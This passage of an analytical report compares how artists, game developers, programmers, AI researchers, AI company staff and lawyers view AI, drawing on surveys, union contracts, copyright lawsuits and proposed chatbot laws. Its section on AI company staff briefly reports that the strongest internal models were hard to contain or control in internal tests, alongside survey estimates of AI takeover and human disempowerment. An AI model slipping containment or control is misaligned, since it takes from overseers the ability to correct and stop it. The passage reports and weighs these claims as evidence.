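The difference was slightly positive and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Employment grew more slowly in some highly exposed occupations in 2023, though the result changed with the method. The rise in hours worked was clearer. In *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*, a summary for the Association for Cultural Economics International, Makridis suggests that artists may be working more intensively without earning more. If so, their hourly pay has fallen although their annual income has not. But he also found that hours began rising in 2022, and ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year. Something else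 must have started the rise, which casts some doubt on the assumption that the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel.

Several features of the study would hide the losses that illustrators and photographers report. It compares artists with one another, so a loss that affected them all equally would not show up. American wage statistics group illustrators with painters and sculptors, and people who give up art drop out of the average. Makridis cautions that the data cover only the early days of the technology, according to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT* (2026). They end in 2024, before the year in which photographers reported that their losses had more than doubled.

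Average income can also stay nearly flat while a minority of artists loses income. If one artist in ten loses 30% of her income and the other nine each gain 3%, the average falls by only 0.3%, too little for a study of this kind to detect. There are signs of such a split in the 2025 writers' survey, where nearly half of freelancers reported reduced demand because of AI, while 21% of advanced users reported an increase.

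The clearest evidence of harm to one group comes from Pixiv, a website for anime- and manga-style art. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) tracked creators who did not adopt AI as their main tool. After the launch of a prominent image generator, illustrators posted significantly less, and their pictures drew fewer bookmarks. Comic artists were less affected, probably because the generator could not easily keep characters and style consistent from panel to panel. Illustrators who drew characters that AI users also favored, such as those from *Pokémon*, cut back the most. The study measures posts and attention, not income, but it supports the illustrators' account without relying on what artists say about AI.

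So the surveys and the earnings data can both be right, because AI has taken work from people who sell single images or routine text, while many other artists have lost little or have gained. The larger numbers are forecasts or come from interested parties. UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, projects that music creators could lose 24% of their revenue by 2028, according to UN News' *Artists face steep income decline due to AI, UNESCO finds*. Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) reports that American job postings for creative professionals rose over six months, but Adobe sells AI tools, and job postings are a poor guide to freelance commissions.

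### Artists and programmers in the same industry

Most of these surveys cover one profession at a time, which makes them hard to compare. The annual survey by the Game Developers Conference (GDC), a trade event, avoids part of this problem because it asks artists, programmers and executives alike how generative AI is affecting the video game industry, though it tailors many other questions to each group. GDC's *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026) surveyed more than 2,300 people, 54% of them in the United States. Generative AI was having a negative effect on the industry, 52% said, while 30% said the effect was mixed and 7% said it was positive.

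Among people in visual and technical arts, 64% called the effect negative. So did 63% of designers and writers and 59% of programmers. Artists made up 16% of respondents and programmers 17%, or about 368 and 391 people, so the standard error of the difference between them is

√(0.64 × 0.36 / 368 + 0.59 × 0.41 / 391) ≈ 0.035.

The five-point gap is therefore about 1.4 standard errors. If artists and programmers in the industry held identical views, random sampling would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. The uncertainty is greater than this because respondents were not a random sample. For example, more than half had attended the conference.

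Artists and programmers may have similar views because they share grievances. AI companies trained their models on publicly available code as well as on pictures, and programmers have sued over it. Both groups also work in an industry that is cutting jobs. Of all respondents, 28% had lost a job in the previous two years, although employers cited AI as a reason in only about 6% of cases. More than 1,600 people wrote an answer when GDC asked what guided their decisions about using AI tools, and about 30% of them opposed any use. They objected mainly to the source of the training data, the energy use and the risk to jobs.

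Views of AI varied more with position in the company than with craft. Most executives did not call its effect positive, but 19% did, nearly three times the overall share and the same as in business operations. Upper management also used AI tools more than lower-ranking staff (47% against 29%). A studio head who saves money with AI keeps some of it, and the saving may come from cutting a concept artist's job.

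The share calling AI's effect negative was 18% in 2024 and 30% in 2025, so it appears to have nearly tripled between 2024 and 2026. GDC warns against comparing years, because it changed the questions and recruited more widely for 2026, and it expects no reliable comparison until 2027. The rise is still likely to be real, though its size is uncertain. The wider recruitment brought in more investors, marketers and support staff, and because business staff were more favorable to AI than developers, this probably held the negative share down. The evidence is weaker for GDC's explanation that people in games like AI less the more they know about it. The survey did not measure knowledge, and the managers and business staff who used AI most were among those most favorable to it.

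### What unions won by contract

Performers and screenwriters in the United States have obtained some of these protections without waiting for legislation. The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023. Under the contract that ended the strike, AI cannot count as a writer, and studios cannot use AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or rights. Studios also cannot require writers to use AI, and they must tell writers when material they give them was generated by AI. The union won neither a ban on using writers' scripts to train AI nor payment for that use. It only reserved the right to argue that such training breaks the contract or the law.

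SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, struck for 118 days the same year, and its contract protects performers most when AI copies a particular person. A studio that scans an actor and uses the replica must get the actor's consent to a reasonably specific description of how it will be used, and must pay for the days the actor would have worked. If a studio builds the replica from existing footage, it still needs consent, but the fee is negotiable. For a "synthetic performer", an invented character who resembles no particular actor, the studio need only notify the union and give it a chance to bargain, so actors have much less protection against competition from AI. About 78% of voting members approved the contract, compared with 99% for the writers' deal, and AI was one of the opponents' main objections.

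Video game performers were on strike from July 2024 to June 2025, mainly over AI. Their contract, which 95% of voters approved, requires consent and disclosure for digital replicas. It also lets performers suspend their consent during a strike, so a company cannot use replicas of striking performers to keep a game in production. The two Hollywood contracts ran until May and June 2026, when studios and unions had to renegotiate the terms. This is a weakness of relying on contracts for protection, because a union may have to make concessions on wages or health care every few years to keep the same clause.

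Union contracts also cover few artists. Among the visual artists whom Jiang and colleagues surveyed, 38% worked in an industry with organized labor and 12% were union members. In the games survey, 12% belonged to a union and a further 62% wanted to join one. American competition law generally prevents freelancers from bargaining together over fees, so they have to rely on public pressure. About 650 freelance photographers have joined a campaign against a new *Wall Street Journal* contract that they fear would expose their pictures to AI training, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Exposure to Risk*. The newspaper says the changes are essential to protect its online archive. Photographers who refuse the contract risk losing the work.

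### Lawsuits and settlements

People without a union can still sue. Visual artists have sued Stability AI and other makers of image generators, novelists have sued OpenAI, and *The New York Times* has sued OpenAI and Microsoft. The American cases depend largely on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission.

The biggest payment so far came from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which authors sued the company that makes the Claude models. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that training on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, which authors often have to share with their publishers. The money compensates for piracy, and the ruling left companies free to train on books they buy. In a survey by the Textbook & Academic Authors Association (2026), 31 of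 60 respondents had filed a claim by early January 2026. The filing period was still open, and some of the other 29 may have had no eligible book.

Another ruling that month, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, linked the artists' complaints about copying and lost income. The judge found for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. But he suggested that copying books to build a system that floods the market with competing books would often be unlawful. On that view, lost sales help prove that the copying was unlawful, so creators have a legal as well as a political reason to document falling income.

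Music companies have used litigation to get licensing deals. Universal Music settled with the AI music company Udio in October 2025, and Warner Music settled with Udio's rival Suno the following month, both in return for licensed products. Such deals pay the record company first, and how much reaches a songwriter or session musician depends on their contracts. Creators' organizations in Britain warn that powerful intermediaries could keep most of the licensing money.

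### Where catastrophic risk ranks

None of these surveys asked artists to rank catastrophic risk against lost income or consent, so artists' priorities are known only from what they raise unprompted and what their organizations demand. Games workers' main objections to AI tools did not include dangerous capabilities or loss of control, but GDC had asked about their own use of the tools, so they had little reason to mention those risks. *Brave New World?* discusses the environment and the wider economy as well as pay, but its proposals all concern creative work. Its foreword uses "existential moment" to describe a threat to careers and culture.

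Some artists do care about catastrophic AI risks. Hollywood actors, for example, supported a California AI safety bill in 2024. Artists and safety advocates are most likely to agree on disclosure, since artists want companies to reveal what they trained on and safety advocates want them to reveal what their models can do. But a law can require one kind of disclosure without the other. An illustrator who learns that her drawings are in a dataset gains evidence for a lawsuit, while a report on whether the model could help someone build a weapon wouldn't help her case.

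## Programmers, AI researchers and AI company staff

Programmers, AI researchers and AI company employees all work with AI every day, but most programmers are only customers of AI companies, most of the AI researchers who answer surveys work at universities, and only the companies' own employees can see the strongest models before release. Public debate often treats the three groups as one, calling them "the tech industry" or "the experts". Pollsters have asked them different questions, which accounts for some of the differences between their answers.

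### Programmers use AI more and like it less than in 2024

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, has asked about AI in its annual survey since 2023. Its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of respondents using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) reports that the share was 83% in the 2026 survey. Among daily users, 31% spent at least four hours of the working day with AI. The use of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, grew faster, from 31% of respondents in 2025 to 59% in a smaller survey in April 2026.

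Programmers' enthusiasm for AI tools fell while their use of them was rising. Between 2024 and 2025 the share with a favorable view dropped from 72% to 60%, and the share with an unfavorable view rose from 6% to 20%. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) the figures were 62% and 22%, so opinion has barely moved since, although the tools have improved a great deal. Among daily users, 71% had a favorable view, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). As with the general public, this may be because people who already liked the tools were more likely to use them daily.

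These are not random samples of programmers. Stack Overflow's *The 2026 Developer Survey is now open for human developers only* (2026) asked people to share the survey as widely as they could, so respondents were self-selected. Of the 30,903 who took part, only 14,428 answered the question about attitudes. Stack Overflow also has reasons both to welcome AI and to oppose it. It sells its archive of answers to companies that build AI, but 64% of respondents now visit the site less often for simple questions.

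The survey's most striking claim is that 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output in 2026, up from 31% in 2025, but the two figures are not comparable. In 2025 respondents placed themselves on a scale of trust. In 2026 they chose between statements, most of which included a condition. The 87% includes the 48% who trusted the output when they could easily verify it, the 16% who trusted AI only for low-risk tasks, and the 16% who trusted it for many tasks but not for important decisions. Somebody who distrusted AI in 2025 and checked everything it wrote could have picked the statement about easy verification in 2026 without changing their mind. Only 6.6% trusted AI for many tasks including important decisions, and 12% did not trust it for most work tasks.

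Programmers can be selective about how they use AI because code is unusually easy to check by running and testing it. About 75% rated AI useful for writing code, but only 35% for communicating with other people. About two thirds used AI to write code in areas they knew well, but they were more cautious with live systems, and only 20% used it to deploy, operate or repair them.

Survey results on job fears depend heavily on the question. Stack Overflow used to ask whether AI threatened respondents' jobs, and 15% thought so in both 2024 and 2025, while the share who were unconcerned rose from 58% to 64%. The company gives these figures in a passage about people learning to program, so they may not describe working programmers. The closest figure for 2026 comes from a question about reasons to avoid AI. Almost 59% gave a reason, and the most common, at 17%, was the fear of losing their skills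 or training their own replacement, according to the Russian news report *Программисты подсели на ИИ, но верить ему по-прежнему боятся* (Antipov, 2026). Because that answer combines two worries, the 17% may include programmers who fear losing their skills but not their jobs.

Other surveys suggest more fear. Lenny's Newsletter, which is popular with tech workers, found that four in ten respondents were worried about losing their job, though the question was not limited to AI. Half of the respondents felt that AI had made them more capable, and the other half felt less sure of their value. This split predicted how they felt about their career better than role, seniority or company size did. CyberMaterial's *Web Devs Fear AI Job Displacement* reports a survey of web developers in which job displacement was the top AI risk, although 74% considered AI tools integral to their work. Workers in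 general also rate the threat to jobs higher than the threat to their own job, so a list of "AI risks" should produce more worry than a question about their own job.

Programmers can like AI as a tool but dislike its effect on their industry, including what managers do with it. Most programmers in the games survey, for instance, thought generative AI was bad for their industry. Surveys about tools are therefore weak evidence of which laws programmers would support. A politician who wanted them in a coalition would learn more from their habits, which show that they want to be able to check AI output and know where it came from.

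### What AI researchers name first

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) emailed a random sample of 99,516 people from about 165,000 who had recently posted AI papers to an online repository. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the 4,260 usable responses. About 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organizations, 81% were men and 25% were in the United States. The survey included an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered. The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three.

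No single worry dominated. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse, meaning incorrect or inappropriate use, at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and jobs at 7.1%. Only 3.4%, or about 126 people, named existential risk, the risk that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm. The team rounds this to 3% and presents it as a corrective to the attention extinction gets in public debate.

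The 3% depends on how the coders defined their categories. Alignment and control, meaning whether AI will follow human values and stay under human control, was a separate category with 4.0% of answers. An answer saying that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was approaching and that people were not ready in terms of safety went into another category, "safety", with 1.6%. Existential risk and alignment together come to at most 7.4%, since one answer could count in both, and that is about the same as jobs. Adding safety, advanced AI and disempowerment brings the total to at most 12%, which would top the list. But a fair comparison would merge other categories too, and nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgment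 shaped the categories.

The 3% is also a poor measure of how many researchers worry about catastrophic risk, because an answer about biological weapons would have counted as malicious use. Karanam found that few people who mentioned misuse described a particular case, so it is unclear how many meant a mass-casualty attack and how many meant something like fake reviews. Those who meant an attack could back a law like California's SB 53 alongside researchers who named extinction.

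They might still disagree about whom the law should regulate. People who worry about misuse may prefer to punish users and leave developers alone. Karanam notes that some technology optimists make this argument, and that it fits well with researchers' attention to what happens after a model leaves the lab. However, two thirds of the respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world effects. This is a general principle, and the survey did not test whether respondents would support a particular rule or accept a cost to uphold it.

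Researchers partly agreed with artists about training data. Only one in four thought AI companies should be free to train on any publicly available text or images, and more than 65% wanted either explicit permission or a right to opt out. Among academic researchers, 47% wanted companies to get the creator's explicit permission, compared with 43% of industry researchers, a difference that was not statistically significant. In an earlier poll, 37% of the British public wanted explicit permission, but 25% answered "don't know", compared with 5% of researchers. Among people with an opinion, about 49% of the public and about 48% of researchers wanted explicit permission.

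Yet only 1.1% of researchers named training data as their greatest worry when asked without prompting. When the UCL team gave the same respondents a list of possible harms, they put the use of data without consent among their top three, along with disinformation and cybercrime. Adding the 4.0% who named privacy as their greatest worry still leaves the total well behind misinformation. Researchers would probably agree with artists about consent, but artists probably could not count on them to campaign for it.

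Researchers and the public differ more about the benefits of AI than about its harms. In the UCL survey, 87% of researchers thought the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a 2023 government survey. Both groups chose the same top three harms. Pew found a similar pattern in the United States, according to NCSA's *Pew Research Center 2024 Artificial Intelligence Survey Published*. Experts were far more enthusiastic than the public, but both groups feared that regulation would fall short.

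### How probable researchers think extinction is

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes an October 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that focuses on the long-run effects of AI. The group asked 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading conferences and journals how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10% or more, according to DailyAI.

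The 3% is a share of people, while the 5% is a probability. A hundred researchers could all believe that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and a 95% chance of filling elections with false news. Asked to name one worry, they might all choose false news, because it is nearly certain, already visible and something a government could act on. UCL would then have recorded 0% for existential risk, and AI Impacts would have recorded a median of 5%.

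The real figures suggest that many researchers think this way. If at least 38% give extinction or something similar a 10% chance, and at most 7.4% name existential risk or control as their main worry, then about three in ten give it a 10% chance but worry most about something else. This assumes that the two samples are comparable, which is only roughly true. The estimate also fits another result from the AI Impacts survey, which asked researchers how concerned they were about a list of scenarios. 86% of researchers were concerned about deepfakes, more than about any other scenario.

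Deciding whether safety regulation is worth having requires the probability, because people insure their houses against fires much less likely than 5%. A legislator who wants to know which law researchers will testify for learns more from the open question, since it comes closer to measuring which issues are foremost in their minds.

Answers to probability questions also depend on wording. AI Impacts randomly gave respondents one of three versions of the extinction question, which asked about AI advances in general, the next 100 years, or human inability to control advanced AI. The median answer was 5% for the first two and 10% for the last. These medians are logically inconsistent, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction. Naming a mechanism probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

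Another experiment, by Karger and colleagues in 2023, produced a much larger effect. They gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The resulting extinction probabilities were almost a million times lower. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and argues that someone who believed the risk was one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%. This is a fair defense of the median, and researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures. But the 5% figure is still imprecise, and Grace says the forecasts should be treated as rough estimates.

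### The dispute between the two teams

O'Donovan and colleagues think the AI Impacts survey asked the wrong question. They argue that it treated researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, though the field is uncertain and divided, and that asking for the probability of extinction leaves little room for researchers who see AI's risks in other terms. They also point out that the organization behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

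Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* had already reported similar complaints from several researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. Some questions required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and later regretted it, because the survey did not specify how extinction would happen. Others objected that AI Impacts had taken money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that gives high priority to extinction risks. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should cover the question.

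AI Impacts has criticized the UCL survey in turn, mainly over who replied. It puts UCL's response rate at 4%, compared with 15% for its own survey, while UCL reports 7.6%. Of the 99,516 people UCL invited, 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey, 5,318 (5.3%) finished it and 4,260 (4.3%) remained in the analysis. AI Impacts' 15% counts everyone who answered at least one question, and about 14% reached the end. The gap in completion rates is therefore still large, at 14% against 5%. AI Impacts also called UCL's choice of population opaque, but the 2026 paper describes it step by step.

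AI Impacts worked harder to limit bias from who replied. It paid respondents $50, sent repeated reminders and described the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of the people who answered one question finished the survey, which suggests that few gave up when they saw the word "extinction". Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, so AI safety enthusiasts did not produce the headline figure.

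That check covers only the people who replied. About 85% did not, and Dietterich's refusal shows that at least some declined because of their opinions. Margaret Mitchell, a scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation and suspects that busy senior researchers often do. AI Impacts found that women were about a third less likely than average to respond and expected less extreme outcomes, although they made up only about a tenth of the researchers it contacted. The UCL team accepts that people interested in its questions were more likely to answer, but does not report testing how much this affected its results.

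The AI Impacts survey has the better method for estimating what researchers would say about extinction if asked, and the UCL survey has the better evidence on what they bring up themselves. Neither survey is recent, and researchers' views may have changed a lot since. AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024 but had not published the results when it wrote its reply to critics. UCL's respondents answered about a year before Stack Overflow first asked programmers about AI agents.

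### The people closest to the strongest models

In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field of extinction risk, surveyed attendees, 59 of whom agreed to have their answers published. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, and the lowest equaled the median AI researcher's estimate in 2023.

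Several of them had outcomes other than extinction in mind. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. The group leaned slightly toward spending less on reducing the risk that AI takes over, while 43 of the 59 wanted to spend more on reducing the risk that people use AI to seize power. When asked which kinds of work most needed more resources, they favored advocacy, policy and governance, and only 15% chose technical safety research.

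Critics objected that the organizers had invited people partly because they shared an outlook, and had circulated memos arguing for some of the positions the survey then found popular. An organizer replied that many attendees probably answered before reading much of this material, but accepted that the event drew people concerned about extinction. The 25% estimate therefore reflects the views of the movement that lobbies for catastrophic-risk laws, not those of experts in general.

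More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 28, 2026. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI does more and more of the work of building its successors. Some lab employees had already supported a California safety bill in 2024. The number of signatures doesn't show what share of staff agrees, because people who disagreed had nothing to sign.

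Anthropic compared its employees with the public in *The AI expectations gap* (2026). Among the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but differed over how fast it would improve. People who expect rapid progress may be thrilled by it, alarmed or both.

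*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 24, 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. "Many" could mean a small or large share of staff, and reporters tend to hear from employees who are worried enough to talk. Still, neither company dismissed the concern in its response. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

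### Does being close to AI make people more worried?

The groups closer to the strongest models seem more worried, but no two groups answered the same question.

| Group | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers, summer 2026 | 14,428 people | View of AI tools at work | 62% favorable |
| AI researchers, summer 2024 | 3,718 people | The one thing that worries them most | 3.4% existential risk, 4.0% alignment and control |
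| AI researchers, October 2023 | 2,778 people | Chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | 59 people | Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25% |
| Anthropic staff, August 2026 | Employees who replied | Will AI be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030? | 91% yes |

Selection could produce much of this pattern even if nobody learned anything from being close to AI. Suppose that 7% of AI researchers consider extinction or loss of control the greatest danger, and that these researchers are ten times as likely as others to join a safety organization. They would then make up about 43% of the researchers who joined (0.7 / (0.7 + 0.93)). A gap between a 5% median and a 25% median is unsurprising when the second group chose the subject as a career.

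Comparing people within one survey is a better test. In the UCL survey, researchers in industry were about as likely as academics to name existential risk, according to Karanam. In the AI Impacts survey, both groups had a median of at least 5%. UCL's industry researchers were more likely than academics to agree that the public worries too much about AI, and they were more worried about hype. If working for a company raised concern about extinction, these surveys should have shown some sign of it.

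The test is weaker than it looks, though, because most industry researchers do not work on the most capable models, and those who do have a financial reason to play down the danger. Their self-interest could cancel out any extra concern that comes from knowing more about the models.

Researchers' answers varied more with their beliefs about AGI than with where they worked. About half of the UCL respondents thought AGI was inevitable, and 5% of these named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of the skeptics. The skeptics were more likely to name hype (10% against 2%). Among the safety leaders, however, expecting AGI soon was only weakly connected with expecting disaster. The correlation between expected dates and risk estimates was −0.25, so differences in the dates account for only about 6% of the variation in the estimates. The connection may be stronger in the wider field, because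 nearly everyone at the summit expected AGI within a couple of decades.

Insiders do seem to know more about the pace of progress. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most forecasts by a broad range of experts fell far short of lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous open problems in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, was proved with the help of AI in November 2026, 14 years before that deadline. This one result doesn't settle whether insiders forecast better. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* objects that one of the panel's questions offered only slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030, so anyone who expected something else had to pick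 the nearest.

People who are right about how fast AI will advance may still be wrong about how dangerous it is. The best evidence that working close to the models itself raises concern comes from the Axios report, which describes employees who had stopped believing that the strongest models could be released safely. Selection at hiring can't easily explain a change of mind in people who already had the job. A survey that questioned the same employees every few months, and followed those who quit, could show how common this change is. Until such a survey exists, a reasonable guess is that selection explains most of the gap between safety leaders and ordinary researchers, and that experience with unreleased models explains some of the recent alarm inside the companies.

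Employees matter to safety regulation more for what they know than for their numbers, because legislators cannot inspect an unreleased model themselves. Employees who hold shares also stand to lose from strict rules, so their support for such rules is more credible than that of people with nothing at stake. *Pacing the Frontier* did not test that support, because it asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible, and the signers would lose little until a government used them.

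## Lawyers: errors, liability and a protected profession

Lawyers have to answer for the mistakes AI makes in their work, which is a more everyday worry than that of the employees who fear unreleased models. A lawyer who cites a court case that AI invented may not find out until the judge looks it up. Licensing also protects lawyers from competition. In the United States this protection extends to advising people on their own cases, while in England and Wales anyone may give legal advice and only certain work, such as conducting a lawsuit, requires authorization.

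### Worry has grown along with use

In mid-2026 LexisNexis, which sells legal databases and AI tools that draw on them, surveyed 543 British legal professionals. Its report, *Scaling up* (2026), found that 94% used AI and 34% used it daily. Yet 83% were concerned about inaccurate or fabricated information, up from 57% in early 2024. Smaller shares worried about leaks of confidential data (53%) and relying on AI too much (52%). The survey also found that 81% felt more comfortable with AI grounded in legal sources, a result that suits LexisNexis' business.

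Other publishers of lawyer surveys have a similar interest. Thomson Reuters sells the legal database Westlaw and the AI assistant CoCounsel, and LexisNexis owns the legal news service Law360. The State Bar of Texas (2026), which every Texas lawyer must join, does not sell AI, but it also found rapid adoption, with AI use among its members rising from 30% in 2024 to 62% in 2026. Of those who chose not to use AI, 59% cited ethical concerns, which could mean professional duties such as confidentiality or wider moral objections. The vendors do have a point about general chatbots, since ChatGPT was the most common tool, used by 63% of the Texas lawyers who used AI, compared with 30% for Westlaw and CoCounsel.

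Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) reports a survey of 395 lawyers at American law firms and 111 in-house lawyers, who work for a single company or other organization. Firm lawyers worried most about wrong answers from AI, followed by malpractice claims, fewer basic tasks for new lawyers, and security lapses. These worries all concern legal practice, but lawyers answering a trade publication's questions about their work had little reason to mention anything else.

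Enthusiasm fell sharply in the same survey. Among firm lawyers who used AI at least three times a week, the share who felt positive about it dropped from 73% in 2025 to 51% in 2026. Among those who used it less, it dropped from 38% to 16%. Part of this could be because lawyers moved between the groups. Frequent users grew from 27% to 47% of firm lawyers, and if the keenest occasional users joined them, the positive share could have fallen in both groups without anyone changing their mind. But the positive share across both groups still fell from about 47% to 32%, assuming that lawyers who never use AI feel the same as occasional users. Most of the decline was matched by a rise in neutral answers, from 21% to 44% among frequent users and from 41% to 58% among the others.

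### The lawyer answers for the machine

On August 17, 2026, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, issued a warning notice, *Misuse of AI*. Under the notice, solicitors remain accountable for their work however they prepare it, because AI has no legal personality. The notice applies existing duties to be competent, supervise junior staff, keep clients' affairs confidential and not mislead a court, and creates no new rules. For example, a solicitor who pastes a client's letters into a public chatbot may permanently lose legal privilege, which keeps communications between lawyer and client out of evidence. Solicitors who disregard the notice risk disciplinary action.

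The SRA received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Survey finds widespread adoption of AI by legal professionals* (2026). That figure leaves out misuse that nobody noticed or reported.

Courts have punished lawyers for invented citations too. In *Ayinde*, an English case from 2025, the court referred a solicitor and a barrister to their regulators after false citations appeared in court papers. Senior lawyers can also be held responsible for their juniors' work. A judge publicly admonished the law firm Pinsent Masons after a junior solicitor used AI to draft two misleading letters, according to The Global Legal Post's *SRA issues AI hallucination warning after 42 reports of potential misuse*. The firm had reported itself to the SRA.

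A federal judge in New York ended a lawyer's case because of false citations and ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three attorneys had broken conduct rules but sanctioned only two of them. The third, a local lawyer who had received the brief at the last minute, still took responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

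So the profession can deal with most AI errors under rules it already has, and lawyers need a national AI law less than illustrators do. These rules punish the user of a faulty tool but not its maker, whereas safety regulation places duties on the maker. Lawyers used to this system might think it adequate for AI in general, or they might resent carrying all the liability for a product they cannot inspect, but the surveys did not include a question about this.

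### Keeping chatbots out of legal advice

Rules of professional conduct do not apply to people who ask a chatbot for legal advice instead of hiring a lawyer. In Thomson Reuters' *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026), half of the legal professionals surveyed saw AI's effect on the unauthorized practice of law as a major threat, up from 36% a year earlier (The Daily Record, 2026). Thomson Reuters drew the respondents from its own lists and left out people unfamiliar with AI.

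In 2024, Thomson Reuters asked professionals which uses of AI they found ethically acceptable. 17% of legal professionals were comfortable with AI giving legal advice, while 65% of tax and accounting professionals were comfortable with AI recommending tax strategies. The tasks are not equivalent, but tax professionals also have less of a monopoly to defend, because they have long competed with unlicensed advisers and software.

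Lawyers also believe AI misleads the public. In the LexisNexis survey, 77% said it was causing clients or the public to misinterpret the law, and a leader at one large firm described a "huge increase in litigation" from people using AI to bring claims. An Australian lawyer told Thomson Reuters that opponents without lawyers sent AI-written letters full of errors, which were expensive for clients to answer. But lawyers are poorly placed to judge how often this happens, because people who get good advice from a chatbot may never need a lawyer. Lawyers also compete with chatbots, which could bias their judgment. The same Australian lawyer thought AI would give many people better access to justice.

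Some bar associations make the case for lawyers directly to the public. *10 Reasons You Should Trust Your Lawyer Over Artificial Intelligence* (Naeem, 2026), on a Texas bar website, says that AI "cannot practice law".

New York's Senate Bill 7263 would bar the owner or operator of a chatbot from letting it give substantive advice that would count as unlicensed practice if a person gave it. The bill covers law and many other licensed professions, and would make the owner or operator liable for any damages. It would exempt developers that only license their technology to others, according to Yolin (2026), in *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*. A company like OpenAI, which runs its own chatbot, would presumably not qualify.

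Under the New York bill, telling users that they were talking to a machine would not be a defense. The stated aim, according to JD Supra's *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*, is that "only human professionals" should give professional advice. That would exclude even a chatbot that gave good advice, although users it had advised well would have no damages to claim.

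A committee of the New York State Bar Association supported the bill in January 2026 but asked legislators to narrow it. The committee's *Memorandum in Support* (2026), which does not represent the whole association, objected that the bill also covered fields such as land surveying and interior design, and could discourage legitimate uses of AI. It suggested starting with fields where public health, safety or constitutional rights are most at stake, which would probably still include legal advice. An article in Bloomberg Government, *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026), argued that courts would have to guess where lawful information ends and unauthorized practice begins. The Senate sent the bill to its Rules Committee on June 5, 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025), and had not passed it by September.

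Health professions have had more success with legislators. Maine bars anyone from offering therapy to the public unless a licensed professional delivers it, and Nebraska bars chatbots from presenting themselves as designed to provide professional mental health care, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Tennessee prohibits AI from posing as a licensed mental health professional (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026). California's law covers health care more broadly and forbids AI from falsely implying that it holds a license (DLA Piper, 2025).

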